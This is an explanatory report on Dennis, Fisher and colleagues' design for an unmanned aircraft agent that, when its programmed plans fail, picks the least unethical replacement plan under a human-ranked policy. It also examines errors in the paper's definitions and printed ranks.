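# How an autonomous aircraft can choose the most ethical plan when its normal plans fail

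## Rational agents, unmanned aircraft and choices between bad options

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person on the ground may steer it by radio, or software may make some of a pilot's decisions. In 2013 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, then at the University of Liverpool, designed software of this kind that follows its programmed plans as long as they work. When none works, the software requests new plans and picks the one that does the least ethical wrong, according to a ranking that people gave it beforehand. The design belongs to machine ethics, the research field that tries to build machines that can consider ethics when they decide what to do.

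A human pilot works under the legal Rules of the Air. These require, for example, that two aircraft approaching head on each turn right, and that an aircraft stay at least 500 feet away from people and structures. Society trusts pilots to follow these rules, and to break them when a life depends on it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that people have to take this on trust, because human behaviour is too opaque to determine in advance. Regulators trust pilots in a similar way. When they certify an aircraft (approve its type for civil airspace), they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep it safe. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, the safety analysis rarely examines the pilot's choices any further.

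Nobody extends that assumption to software. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, summarises British guidelines under which an unmanned aircraft should be no less safe than a manned one and should behave equivalently. A remote pilot can supply the missing judgement only while the radio link holds. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, also by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, warns that losing the link could make an aircraft with no autonomy dangerous to others. However, engineers can inspect a program and build it to meet a requirement, including an ethical one. Dennis and colleagues give the example that the aircraft should never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option. This requirement is hard to apply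 when every option breaks a rule, damages property or puts someone at risk, because the aircraft still has to do something.

### A decision-maker on top of an autopilot

The Liverpool work uses a hybrid architecture, which separates decisions from flying. Fisher and colleagues describe three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, including the engine, sensors and control surfaces. The middle layer consists of conventional controllers, such as an autopilot, which make continuous small corrections. The top layer is an agent, a program that makes the high-level decisions. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there alone, and the agent is needed again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong.

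The layers between the agent and the aircraft's hardware add detail to commands and simplify sensor readings. If the agent orders a turn to heading 0°, the flight control system works out the exact control inputs. A sensor may register another aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8° at 161.3 knots, but the agent may receive only the fact that the separation is safe. A program that handles a limited number of yes-or-no facts is far easier to analyse exhaustively than the physics of flight. Certification authorities already know the lower layers from ordinary aircraft, so the new analysis can concentrate on the agent.

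The top layer could be many kinds of program, including a neural network, but the reasons for a neural network's choices are hard to recover. Fisher and colleagues want a *rational agent*, which has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to give them if asked. Engineers used to ask what a system does and when. Dennis and Fisher's *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* adds the question of why an autonomous system chose to do it.

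Programmers usually build rational agents using the beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which programmers mostly call goals, are its long-term aims. Intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. Webster and colleagues stress that these words are metaphors, and that the program has no beliefs or wishes in the human sense. The words are convenient because people already use them to explain behaviour.

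Their simulated aircraft, VEC123, gives a small example. Its agent is written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. Suppose the aircraft is standing on the ramp, where aircraft park. The agent has the goal of completing its mission, and it holds beliefs about its position, its fuel level and whether air traffic control has cleared it to taxi. One of its plans, slightly simplified, looks like this:

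- **Trigger:** the time has come to check the aircraft's subsystems again.
- **Guard:** the agent believes that it is at the ramp, that it has clearance to taxi, and that it knows its position and fuel level.
- **Body:** ask the route planner for a taxi route, and record that the agent is now waiting for one.

When the trigger occurs and the guard is true, the agent adds the steps in the body to an intention and carries them out. Without the clearance, the guard is false and the aircraft stays where it is.

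Programmers normally write all these plans in advance. In the example, the route planner only fills in a route; a person had already decided that the agent should ask for one at that point. This makes the agent's behavior readable but limits it to situations that somebody foresaw. If no plan's guard fits the situation, a standard BDI agent has no action to take.

### Checking the agent against the Rules of the Air

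Before they turned to ethics, the Liverpool researchers wanted evidence that such an agent obeys the law. They used model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a model of one. The user supplies the program and a property that should always hold, and the checker tests the property at each state. Where more than one thing could happen next, such as a sensor raising an alert or not, the checker follows one branch to the end, then returns and follows the others. If the property fails, the checker stops and prints the path that led to the failure. If it searches every branch without finding a failure, the property holds in every run that the modelled surroundings allow. An ordinary test covers only one run. Model checking can take a long time, though, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of branches.

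Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, first applied the technique to a selected subset of the rules. One of them forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission, and its formal version is short:

□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

Here □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that in every run, whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. The later study of VEC123 extended the list to twenty-three properties. Fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the conduct that people expect of a competent pilot whether or not a rule requires it, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

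One error found in that study shows why exhaustive search is useful. The agent received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them, so it could hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulation missed the error because the simulated aircraft always set off with plenty of fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the repair, a complete check of the same property took almost two hours and covered 365 states.

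Rules that contain distances were harder to check. For the 500-foot rule, Webster and colleagues had to add a simple model of the airspace, with an intruder flying straight at the aircraft. The rule held for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. But at the longest range, the model gave a closest approach of 1,129 feet, compared with 820 in the flight simulator, at least partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantaneously. A realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929. The check was therefore exhaustive, but only for a somewhat inaccurate model.

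Most of the other properties concern only the agent's choices, not physical quantities. They rest on the assumption that the sensors are accurate, the planner returns sensible routes and the controls follow them. Fisher and colleagues defend the restriction to choices by arguing that nobody can model the real world perfectly, and that people judge one another in a similar way, by whether someone made the safest choice their information allowed. The restriction also distinguishes an agent that knowingly picks a dangerous option from one that runs into danger because its beliefs were wrong.

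That defence seems fair, but a different gap matters more here. Webster and colleagues used the same formula for two of the requirements they formalised, turning right when another aircraft approaches head on and taking all possible measures to avoid a collision. Under this formula, an agent that believes there is an intruder will eventually believe that it has switched to its "emergency avoid" phase. The planner then supplies a route to the right. They justify treating this as "all possible measures" because the agent's design gave it nothing else to do. This is correct for that program, but a pilot who had turned right and still saw the other aircraft coming would try something else.

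According to the same study, deliberately breaking a rule may sometimes be the safest course and could be part of airmanship, but none of the study's fifteen airmanship properties covers this.

### Ethics in the design and ethics in the program

The philosopher James Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, divided ethical agents into four kinds, a distinction that helps to classify an autonomous aircraft. The weakest kind is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest is a full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, with consciousness and free will. The two kinds in between are the relevant ones for aircraft.

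An *implicitly* ethical machine has ethical considerations built into its design. Examples include autopilots and, from Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, cockpit devices that warn of an approaching collision. An *explicitly* ethical machine processes ethical information about its situation and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor (2007) allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between the two may in some cases be one of degree.

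On this scale, the agent that obeys the Rules of the Air is implicitly ethical. Its programmers turned the head-on rule into a plan for turning right. The agent has no record that this plan is a legal duty or of how bad it would be to depart from it, so it cannot weigh the rule against a life. The 2013 agent has a list of things to avoid and consults it when choosing, which makes it explicitly ethical, though only modestly so, since people fix both the list and its order.

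### Why a veto is not enough

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already built a component that applies explicit rules. They designed this *ethical governor* for armed military aircraft and tested it in simulation. It sits between the part of the system that proposes actions and the machinery that carries them out, and it checks every proposed use of lethal force. It allows an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition, such as the ban on striking hospitals, and at least one standing order calls for it. Otherwise it blocks the attack and the aircraft continues its mission. In one simulated flight, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

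Dennis and colleagues connect this approach with Matteo Turilli's argument that norms bind machines differently from people. A person can disregard a norm and take the punishment, but punishment means nothing to a machine, so a norm can bind it only as a constraint that prevents the violation.

For a weapon this works well, because holding fire is nearly always possible and breaches none of the prohibitions. But suppose an aircraft loses its engine and will come down within minutes. One plan breaches the low-flying rule, a second also wrecks a fence, and a third ends in a crowd. Write *P* for the set of available plans and *V(p)* for the constraints that plan *p* breaches. A pure veto leaves the plans that breach nothing:

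{ *p* ∈ *P* : *V(p)* = ∅ }

Here that set is empty, because the veto rejects both the fence and the crowd, and it gives no basis for choosing between them. Leaving the controls alone isn't a neutral option, since the aircraft would still come down somewhere. Arkin's governor later looks for the weapon and release point that would cause the least collateral damage, but it compares only options that have passed every prohibition.

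The principle that Fisher and colleagues proposed for safe agents has the same problem. Under this principle, an agent never intends a goal that it believes will eventually lead to something bad. If every available goal leads to something bad, the agent intends nothing. Fisher and colleagues left it to future work to grade bad outcomes by seriousness and probability, and to let an agent reason about new plans.

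Dropping constraints one at a time until some plan passes the veto would produce an answer, but someone would first have to rank the constraints to decide the order. For example, the low-flying rule should presumably be dropped before the rule against hitting people.

Dennis and colleagues accept this and make the ranking explicit. They place the governor inside the agent, where it acts before the agent commits to a plan. They also treat ethical constraints, which they call *concerns*, as soft, so the agent may breach one, but only when it has no plan that is more ethical. Two years later, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) used "governor" in this broader sense, for a component that assesses a system's options and prunes them to select the most ethical. For the aircraft, people rank the concerns by seriousness in an *ethical policy*, and an outside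 planner supplies the new plans, labelling each with the concerns it risks breaching.

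## How the agent ranks plans and when it does so

### General concerns and the outcomes that breach them

To show how the method works, Dennis and colleagues propose an example ranking of four concerns for an aircraft that flies only in civilian settings: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. Harming people is the worst breach, and damaging property is the least serious.

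Moral philosophers call concerns of this kind *formal*. A formal concern holds in many situations, but it is too general for an agent to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left may injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground but do no harm when it is in the air. The agent therefore works with *substantive* concerns, each of which specifies an observable outcome that would breach a formal concern in a particular context. In the prototype, the contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing, take-off and landing, and the aircraft is always in exactly one.

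Each entry in the ethical policy has three parts:

E(*c*, *φ*, *i*)

Here *c* is the context, *φ* is the outcome to avoid, and *i* is the rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A larger number means a worse breach. Suppose that in context *c* the outcomes *φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and *φ*₄ would harm people, animals, the aircraft and property respectively. The policy for that context is then:

E(*c*, *φ*₁, 4), E(*c*, *φ*₂, 3), E(*c*, *φ*₃, 2), E(*c*, *φ*₄, 1)

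The numbers only put the concerns in order, so a breach of rank 4 isn't four times as bad as a breach of rank 1. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) make explicit that two concerns can share a rank when they repeat the definition of a policy from the later journal article on the aircraft, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). The order must be total, meaning any two concerns can be compared, but it need not be strict, so two breaches may be equally bad. Every policy also includes a dummy concern that always holds, ranked so that any real breach is strictly worse than none.

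People write the substantive entries by hand, and the program doesn't link each substantive concern to the formal concern behind it. Dennis and colleagues left out these links because they knew all the contexts beforehand. This makes the program simpler, but it also means the program can't use the links to check the substantive order against the formal one. They describe a substantive policy as a refinement of the formal one, which suggests that it should keep the same order. But in one of their flight scenarios, damage to airport equipment ranks above damage to the aircraft itself, the reverse of the formal order. There may be a good reason for this, since other aircraft depend on that equipment, but the agent has no record of one.

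### Soft constraints that all apply at once

The concerns are soft, so the agent may breach any of them, even the one about people. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this with the more common practice of judging each choice as either ethical or unethical.

A constraint can also be made soft by adding a penalty to plans that violate it. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) simulated a robot that patrols a warehouse and should avoid squares where a person is standing. They programmed this norm once as a flat prohibition and once as a penalty added to the travel cost. In their simplest example, the detour around a person has a travel cost of 4, while the direct route has a travel cost of 2 plus the penalty for disturbing the person. The robot takes the direct route when the penalty is 1 and the detour when it is 3.

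Under the aircraft's policy, the agent doesn't weigh a breach against fuel or delay when it compares two plans ethically, and no number of minor breaches adds up to a serious one. People therefore don't have to decide how much an injury is worth, but they also can't tell the agent that a tiny saving of one kind isn't worth a large loss of another.

Philosophers have long studied a different kind of norm, the *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which specifies what someone ought to do if they breach another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of promising to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise, and if you do, you ought not to apologise when you see her on Saturday. If you break it, you ought to apologise. The logicians van der Torre and Tan likewise say such an obligation comes into force only when someone violates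 another.

These obligations are surprisingly hard to express in logic. Write O for "it ought to be that", *k* for keeping the promise and *a* for apologising. The story then becomes four statements:

O*k*, O(*k* → ¬*a*), ¬*k* → O*a*, ¬*k*

In Standard Deontic Logic, a widely taught logic of obligation, O¬*a* follows from the first pair of statements and O*a* from the second pair. Both cannot hold in this logic, so an ordinary story leads to a contradiction.

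Dennis and colleagues see a resemblance between contrary-to-duty obligations and their ranked concerns. Both are meant for situations in which some breach is unavoidable. But a contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after a more important one is breached, whereas all the aircraft's concerns apply from the start. If the concern about property applied only after the aircraft had breached the concern about people, the agent would have no reason to avoid a fence during a landing that threatened nobody. Because all the concerns apply, a plan that hits both a person and a fence breaches two of them, and the agent can compare it with a plan that hits only the fence.

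The ranking also avoids the contradiction, because the agent only works out which of two plans is worse and never derives a list of things it ought to do. However, the policy does not naturally cover a duty that arises from a breach, such as reporting damage after causing it. Programmers would have to treat the aftermath as a separate context.

### Ordinary plans come first

The agent uses the ranking only when it has no plan for its situation, or when it has tried one and the plan doesn't appear to be working. Otherwise it follows its ordinary plans, which Dennis and colleagues assume are ethical by default and already verified against the Rules of the Air.

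Dennis and Fisher explain this division in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Engineers can test or verify normal operation in advance, but exceptional circumstances may call for planning or learning software, which is inherently difficult to verify. An ethical check at the moment of choice is therefore more valuable in those circumstances. In a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis calls this arrangement ethical reasoning as a fallback. She also distinguishes systems that confine ethics to one component, as the aircraft agent does, from "global" systems that treat every decision as an ethical one.

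Dennis and colleagues built the fallback into Gwendolen, the programming language of the earlier aircraft, and named the extended language Ethan. A Gwendolen agent works through its intentions in turn, carrying out one step of each and checking for new sensor readings and messages. When a step requires a new plan, the agent collects every plan that fits the situation and picks one. An Ethan agent follows a longer procedure:

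1. It looks for a programmed plan that fits the situation and that it hasn't yet tried for the current goal.
2. It records the plan it selects, together with the values that matched the plan to the situation, and links this record to the goal.
3. If the goal remains unachieved, it looks for another untried plan.
4. When it has none left, it sends a request to the outside planner, called the ethical planner.
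5. The planner returns its labelled plans, and the agent adds them to its library.
6. The agent carries out the least unethical of the plans that it hasn't tried. If this plan fails too, the agent moves on to the ones that remain.

The record in step 2 lets the agent detect that it is stuck. Without it, an aircraft that had turned right to avoid an intruder would select the same plan again, because the plan would still fit the situation. The drawback is that the agent cannot repeat a plan for the same goal even when the reason for the failure has passed. If a vehicle blocked the aircraft's approach and then drove away, the original approach might now be the best plan, but the agent could not select it.

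The Ethan agent compares plans ethically only when it has no ordinary plan that works, even if an ordinary plan would cause harm. This is safe only if the ordinary plans are ethical, but they have been verified only against the Rules of the Air. A pilot who sees that a lawful manoeuvre endangers someone can reject it at once, whereas the agent has to run out of lawful plans before it considers an unlawful one, and it may not have time to do that in a fast emergency.

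### What the planner receives and returns

The agent's request to the planner contains the current goal and the concerns relevant to the current context. The planner needs the concerns to label its plans, but it doesn't need the concerns' ranks because the agent compares the plans.

Dennis and colleagues considered having the agent send its whole policy to the planner, which would then return only the most ethical plan. They decided against it because it would reveal the policy to the planner, which they say can be undesirable in some cases, although they don't describe one. Verification is arguably a stronger reason, because a check of the agent would not cover a choice made by the planner.

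A planner without the ranks cannot steer its search away from serious breaches. It might return three plans that all endanger people and miss a fourth that would only damage a fence. The agent would then correctly choose the least bad of the three, but that plan would still endanger people.

The prototype could not show how often this would happen because it had no real planner. Dennis and colleagues instead hard-coded what they call pseudo-planners for each flight scenario, which return a fixed list of plans with fixed labels. They name existing planning systems as candidates for the job, in particular a route planner for unmanned aircraft, but they did not aim to build one. Their experiments therefore test what the agent does with labelled plans but do not test whether a planner could label them correctly. Each label marks a risk of breaching a concern, but does not indicate how likely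 the breach is or how much harm it would do.

### Comparing two plans

Dennis and colleagues want the agent to favour plans that breach the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". These aims can conflict, so the agent needs a rule that combines them. The 2013 paper supplies one as its Definition 1. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the sets of concerns that plans *p*₁ and *p*₂ breach. As printed, *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if either of these clauses holds:

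1. *S*₂ contains a concern whose rank is higher than the rank of every concern in *S*₂.
2. At some rank *i*, *S*₁ contains fewer concerns than *S*₂, and for each concern in *S*₁ with a rank *k* higher than *i*, *S*₂ contains exactly one concern of rank *k*.

If neither clause holds, the plans are equally ethical.

The evident intention is simpler than the wording. Count each plan's breaches at every rank and compare the counts, starting with the worst rank. If the counts are equal, go down to the next rank. The first difference decides, and the plan with fewer breaches at that rank wins. With *n*₁(*r*) and *n*₂(*r*) for the number of breaches of rank *r* in the two plans, the rule is:

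*p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if *n*₁(*r\**) < *n*₂(*r\**), where *r\** = max { *r* : *n*₁(*r*) ≠ *n*₂(*r*) }

If the counts agree at every rank, the plans tie, and the 2013 paper gives no rule for breaking the tie.

The agent ranks plans by the gravity of their breaches first, and the number of breaches matters only among those of the same rank. The four example concerns are ranked from 4 for people down to 1 for property. An aircraft with a failed engine might be able to land beside a crowd, in a pasture full of cattle, or through a fence, which would also damage the aircraft. Landing by the crowd has one breach of rank 4, landing in the pasture has one of rank 3, and landing through the fence has two, of ranks 2 and 1. The agent chooses the fence, even though it breaches more concerns, because both breaches are less serious than those of the other plans.

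This is a lexicographic comparison, like alphabetical order, where a later letter counts only if the earlier ones match. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) defines a similar "quantitative" order, which compares plans level by level according to how many values are at stake. Dennis and colleagues point to an agent that Sardiña and Shapiro described in 2003, which selects plans in much the same way but ranks goals instead of concerns.

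Because the rule counts concerns, its result depends on how finely people divide them. Suppose the policy has a single concern for all property. A plan that wrecks a fence and a barn breaches it once, so it ties with a plan that wrecks only the fence. If the policy lists fences and barns separately at the same rank, the plan that spares the barn wins. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher admit that the field has no settled view of what makes a suitable unit. They note that Ethan treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are matters of safety.

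### Two faults in the printed definition

As written, clause 1 requires a concern in *S*₂ to outrank every concern in *S*₂, including itself, which is impossible. The second *S*₂ must be a typo for *S*₁. With that change, the clause makes *p*₁ more ethical whenever the worst breach in *p*₂ outranks every breach in *p*₁. It also ranks a plan with no breaches above any plan that has one.

The problem with clause 2 is the phrase "exactly one". Suppose *p*₁ has two breaches of rank 3, and *p*₂ has the same two plus a breach of rank 1. *p*₁ is clearly better, and it meets the clause's requirement of fewer breaches at rank 1. But the clause also requires *p*₂ to have exactly one breach of rank 3, and it has two, so the clause fails and the plans tie.

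Taken literally, clause 2 can also make each of two plans more ethical than the other. Let *p*₁ have two breaches of rank 3, and let *p*₂ have one of rank 3 and one of rank 1. The clause makes *p*₁ more ethical because it has fewer breaches at rank 1 and each of its rank-3 breaches has exactly one counterpart in *p*₂. It also makes *p*₂ more ethical because *p*₂ has fewer breaches at rank 3. Requiring equal counts at every higher rank, instead of "exactly one", fixes both examples.

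The researchers could easily have missed this. No plan in their three flight scenarios breaches two concerns of the same rank, so "exactly one" happens to give the intended answer every time.

### A later wording gives a different order

In the 2021 talk, Dennis summarised the rule under the heading of prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them. Her example of a ranking is that killing is worse than stealing, which is worse than lying. A plan is worse than another, in her summary, if any of the following is true:

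- It breaches a concern and the other plan breaches none.
- Leaving aside the concerns that both plans breach, its worst breach is more serious than the other plan's worst breach.
- The worst breaches are equally bad, but it breaches more concerns in total.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) repeated the summary unchanged. The summary's rule differs from counting by rank once the worst breaches are equal, though the two sound alike. Counting by rank then compares breaches at the next rank down, while the summary's rule goes straight to the total. The plans below were invented for this report to show the difference.

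| Plan | Breaches of rank 3 | Breaches of rank 2 | Breaches of rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Damages a road | None | Damages the aircraft and a fence |
| B | Damages a railway | Harms livestock | None |
| C | Damages a road | Harms livestock | None |

Plans A and B each have one breach of rank 3. If breaches are counted by rank, A is better because it has no breach of rank 2, while B has one. Under the 2021 wording, B is better because the plans' worst breaches are equally bad and B has two breaches in total to A's three.

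Plan C shows that the 2021 wording can also rank plans inconsistently. A and C both damage the road, so the wording sets that breach aside. What remains has rank 1 for A and rank 2 for C, so A is better. B and C tie because their remaining breaches are equally serious and their totals are equal. A is therefore worse than B but better than C, even though B and C are supposed to be equally ethical. If A and B each gain a different extra breach of rank 1, C becomes better than B. Each plan is then worse than one of the others, so an agent that followed this wording would have no least unethical plan to select.

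Counting violations by rank cannot produce a circular ranking, because each plan has one fixed list of counts. The talk slide is a compressed explanation, so it would be unfair to read it as a specification. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher say only that the agent favours plans with the fewest violations in number and gravity, and they refer readers to the 2016 article for the details of the order. Both versions select the same plans in the three flight scenarios, but the difference could matter for a real planner, which might well return plans with long lists of violations.

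### What "unforeseen" means

In the 2013 paper's title, "unforeseen circumstances" refers only to the programmed plans running out. People still listed every context in advance, along with the concerns that apply in it and their ranks. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent is autonomous in its choice of actions but not in its choice of concerns or policy.

*Formal Raising* (2026), a later proposal for building ethical checks into the development of AI, describes the aircraft agent as selecting the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. The policy limits the agent's choice as much as the available plans do. Suppose one landing would spill fuel into a reservoir and another would bend a wing. If nobody listed pollution as a concern, the planner has no label for the spill, so the reservoir landing appears to breach nothing and the agent ranks it above the other. In a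 context nobody listed, no policy entry would apply, so every plan would look equally good.

In the prototype, the agent had no plan of its own for the emergency, but the researchers had already written the replacement plans and their labels into the pseudo-planner.

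## Brake failure on the runway: a first choice, and how the numbers can mislead

Dennis and colleagues prepared three emergencies for the agent, based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a holder of a UK private pilot's licence. In the simplest, the unmanned aircraft is lining up on the runway for take-off when its brakes fail. Ahead of it, a manned aircraft is crossing the runway on a taxiway. There are runway lights on both sides, which an aircraft can damage by taxiing over them. On the right there is also an airport worker who has strayed into the area where aircraft move.

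Four concerns apply during line-up. The worst breach is a collision with a manned aircraft (rank 4), followed by a collision with people (rank 3), a collision with airport hardware such as the lights (rank 2) and damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1). The ethical planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1 and 2 |
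| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the worst breaches first, so it turns left. Continuing straight toward the manned aircraft breaches only one concern, so an agent that merely counted breaches would have chosen that option.

The labels are incomplete. The right turn also crosses runway lights, but its label leaves out airport hardware. A collision with the manned aircraft would presumably damage the unmanned one and hurt people, but that route's label lists only one concern. Adding the missing concerns makes both routes worse, so the left turn is still the best choice.

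Most people would probably agree with the left turn, because it is the only route that doesn't put anyone in danger. If something blocked the left side, the choice would be much harder. The agent would turn right, towards the staff member, because manned aircraft rank above people. Dennis and colleagues give no reason for that order. A manned aircraft may carry many passengers or only a pilot, but its rank is 4 in both cases.

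### From normal take-off to the left turn

The printed program for this scenario is short. The agent starts with the belief that it is in the line-up phase and with the goal of starting up, which its first plan immediately turns into the goal of completing the mission. Three more plans serve that goal:

1. If the agent is in the line-up phase and hasn't yet polled the vehicle's sensors, it polls them and records that it has done so.
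2. If it has polled the sensors, believes that all is well and has no route, it asks the route planner for normal take-off routes.
3. If it has polled the sensors, believes that all is well and has a route, it tells the control system to follow the route.

The agent infers that all is well, without a sensor reporting it, whenever it does not believe that the brakes have failed completely. This rule relies on the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything the agent cannot derive from its beliefs counts as false. If the brakes failed and the sensor missed it, the agent would therefore carry on with the take-off. A steering fault would not stop the agent from believing that all is well, because the printed rule mentions only the brakes.

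Suppose the agent learns of the brake failure after it has polled the sensors. It can no longer derive that all is well, so the guards of plans 2 and 3 become false. The guard of plan 1 is already false because the polling is done. The agent still has its goal but no plan for it, so it sends the goal and the four concerns to the ethical planner.

The planner returns three plans, one for each route, that differ only in their routes and labels. They all have the same trigger (the goal of completing the mission) and the same guard (the belief that the brakes have failed). The agent selects the left turn and passes it to the control system, which steers the aircraft.

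Dennis and colleagues describe the planner as producing the routes quickly. It would need to, because while the agent waits for an answer, an aircraft without brakes keeps rolling straight ahead, which is the worst of the three routes. A pseudo-planner with a fixed list can return routes almost at once, but a real planner would need time to work them out and predict what each might hit.

Turning off the runway does not complete the mission, and an Ethan agent with an unachieved goal moves on to its next untried plan, which here is the right turn. Something must therefore end the goal once the aircraft has left the runway. The printed program has no such step, but it is abridged.

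### The printed ranks run backwards

The abridged program begins with the ethical policy, and its ranks are the reverse of those in the description of the scenario:

| Concern | Rank in the description | Rank in the printed program |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
| Do not collide with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Do not collide with people | 3 | 2 |
| Do not collide with manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

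If a larger number is worse, the printed ranks give the left turn breaches of ranks 4 and 3, the right turn breaches of ranks 4 and 2, and going straight on a breach of rank 1 only. The agent would therefore go straight on, towards the manned aircraft. It would still choose this route if the labels were completed, because all three routes would then have a breach of rank 4, but only the two turns would also have a breach of rank 3.

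The printed ranks would give the right answer if smaller numbers were worse, but Dennis and colleagues define larger numbers as worse. Their printed program for the second flight scenario follows that definition, with rank 4 for colliding with an aircraft and rank 2 for breaking a Rule of the Air. A single selection procedure could not read both lists correctly.

The most likely explanation is a misprint in the abridged listing, not an error in the program the researchers ran. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, and Dennis gave the same result in her 2021 talk. According to the talk, the work is available in the public MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework, so other people can inspect it.

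In the paper's general example of a policy, the outcomes *φ*₁ to *φ*₄ have ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *φ*₁ is harm to people. The ranks printed for the runway scenario follow the same sequence, but there *φ*₁ is damage to the aircraft itself. Somebody may have copied the pattern without noticing that the symbols had changed meaning. The notation makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the paper's general order uses a "greater than" style of sign with the concern that is less serious to breach on the greater side, whereas a greater rank means a more serious breach.

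Reversed ranks could go unnoticed for a long time in a working aircraft. The agent doesn't use the ranks in normal operation. Even in an emergency, it would still choose a harmless plan if the planner found one, because any breach is worse than none under either numbering. It would also still choose a plan that damages a light over one that damages the same light and injures somebody. The error matters only when every plan does some harm and the agent has to trade one kind of harm for another, which is what the ranking was meant for. Engineers could find the error immediately by running the brake failure scenario and watching which way the aircraft turns, but not by proving that the agent follows its ranking, since it would be following the reversed one.

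A mistake in the order of just part of the list can change what an aircraft does. *REBAR* (2026), which proposes a way to score the ethical behaviour of autonomous systems, includes a test with a four-rotor drone that searches an area for assets such as a mobile radar. In two runs that differed only in the order of priorities, the drone chose different places to search and different things to approach, and it flew different paths. These priorities guided a search, so the comparison with ranked harms is loose.

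### Is the aircraft worth more than the lights?

The scenario also reverses part of the paper's general order by ranking damage to airport hardware as worse than damage to the aircraft. This time the difference looks deliberate, because the low-fuel scenario also ranks damage to the aircraft last.

The difference does not affect the agent's choice in the brake failure, because the left turn puts both the aircraft and the lights at risk. It would matter if one way off the runway broke a light but left the aircraft intact, and another missed the lights but ended in a ditch. The agent would choose the ditch under the scenario's order and drive over the light under the general order.

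The scenario's order seems better here, because other aircraft need the lights, while damage to an aircraft with nobody on board is mainly a financial loss for its owner. But this depends on what the property is. A policy that had one concern for all property, and ranked it above the aircraft, would require sacrificing an expensive aircraft to save an empty shed, which would be odd.

The mismatch would matter more under an extension that Dennis and colleagues propose for contexts that nobody listed in advance. A second software agent would represent the context. The aircraft would send its formal concerns to this agent, which would reply with the concrete outcomes that would breach them there. An airport's agent might reply that breaking a runway light counts as damaging property. The aircraft could then rank the outcomes only by its formal order, so it would damage the light rather than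 itself, whereas the researchers chose the opposite when they ranked the same outcomes by hand.

The agent also can't simply combine ranks from different contexts. Dennis and colleagues give the example of two overlapping contexts. *φ*₁ has rank 1 in both, while *φ*₂ has rank 2 in the first and *φ*₃ has rank 2 in the second. Although *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ have the same rank, nobody has compared them, so the agent cannot tell which is worse. The prototype avoids the problem because its contexts never overlap.

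### Who should set the order

Dennis and colleagues write that the concerns and policies are "constructed externally", which leaves open who constructs them. They credit the two aviation experts with helping to shape the scenarios but do not say who chose the ranks. In their 2016 article, they suggest that the policy should incorporate the views of the people a bad decision would affect most.

That principle is reasonable, but it would not settle the hardest choice on the runway. The people most affected are the staff member and those in the manned aircraft. If the left side were blocked, the order of ranks 3 and 4 would determine which of them the autonomous aircraft endangered, and they would be unlikely to agree on that order. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged in 2018 that there is no consensus on the key moral values or on how to decide between competing ethical rules in a specific context.

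In 2024, Dennis and Fisher argued that an agent's developer or deployer has the duty to ensure that its reasoning is ethical, because the agent cannot decide its own criteria for right and wrong. The developer and deployer may be different parties. A manufacturer might want one policy for every aircraft it sells, while an operator knows the airfield and what a broken light there would mean.

The people affected could also approve the policy before anyone uses it. In her talk, Dennis said that stakeholders can do this "in theory", but she listed identifying them among the open questions. The misprint suggests that stakeholders could also misread the policy. Someone who assumed that 1 in the printed ranks meant "first priority" would find the ranks sensible and approve them, but an agent that treated larger numbers as worse would then do the opposite of what that person wanted.

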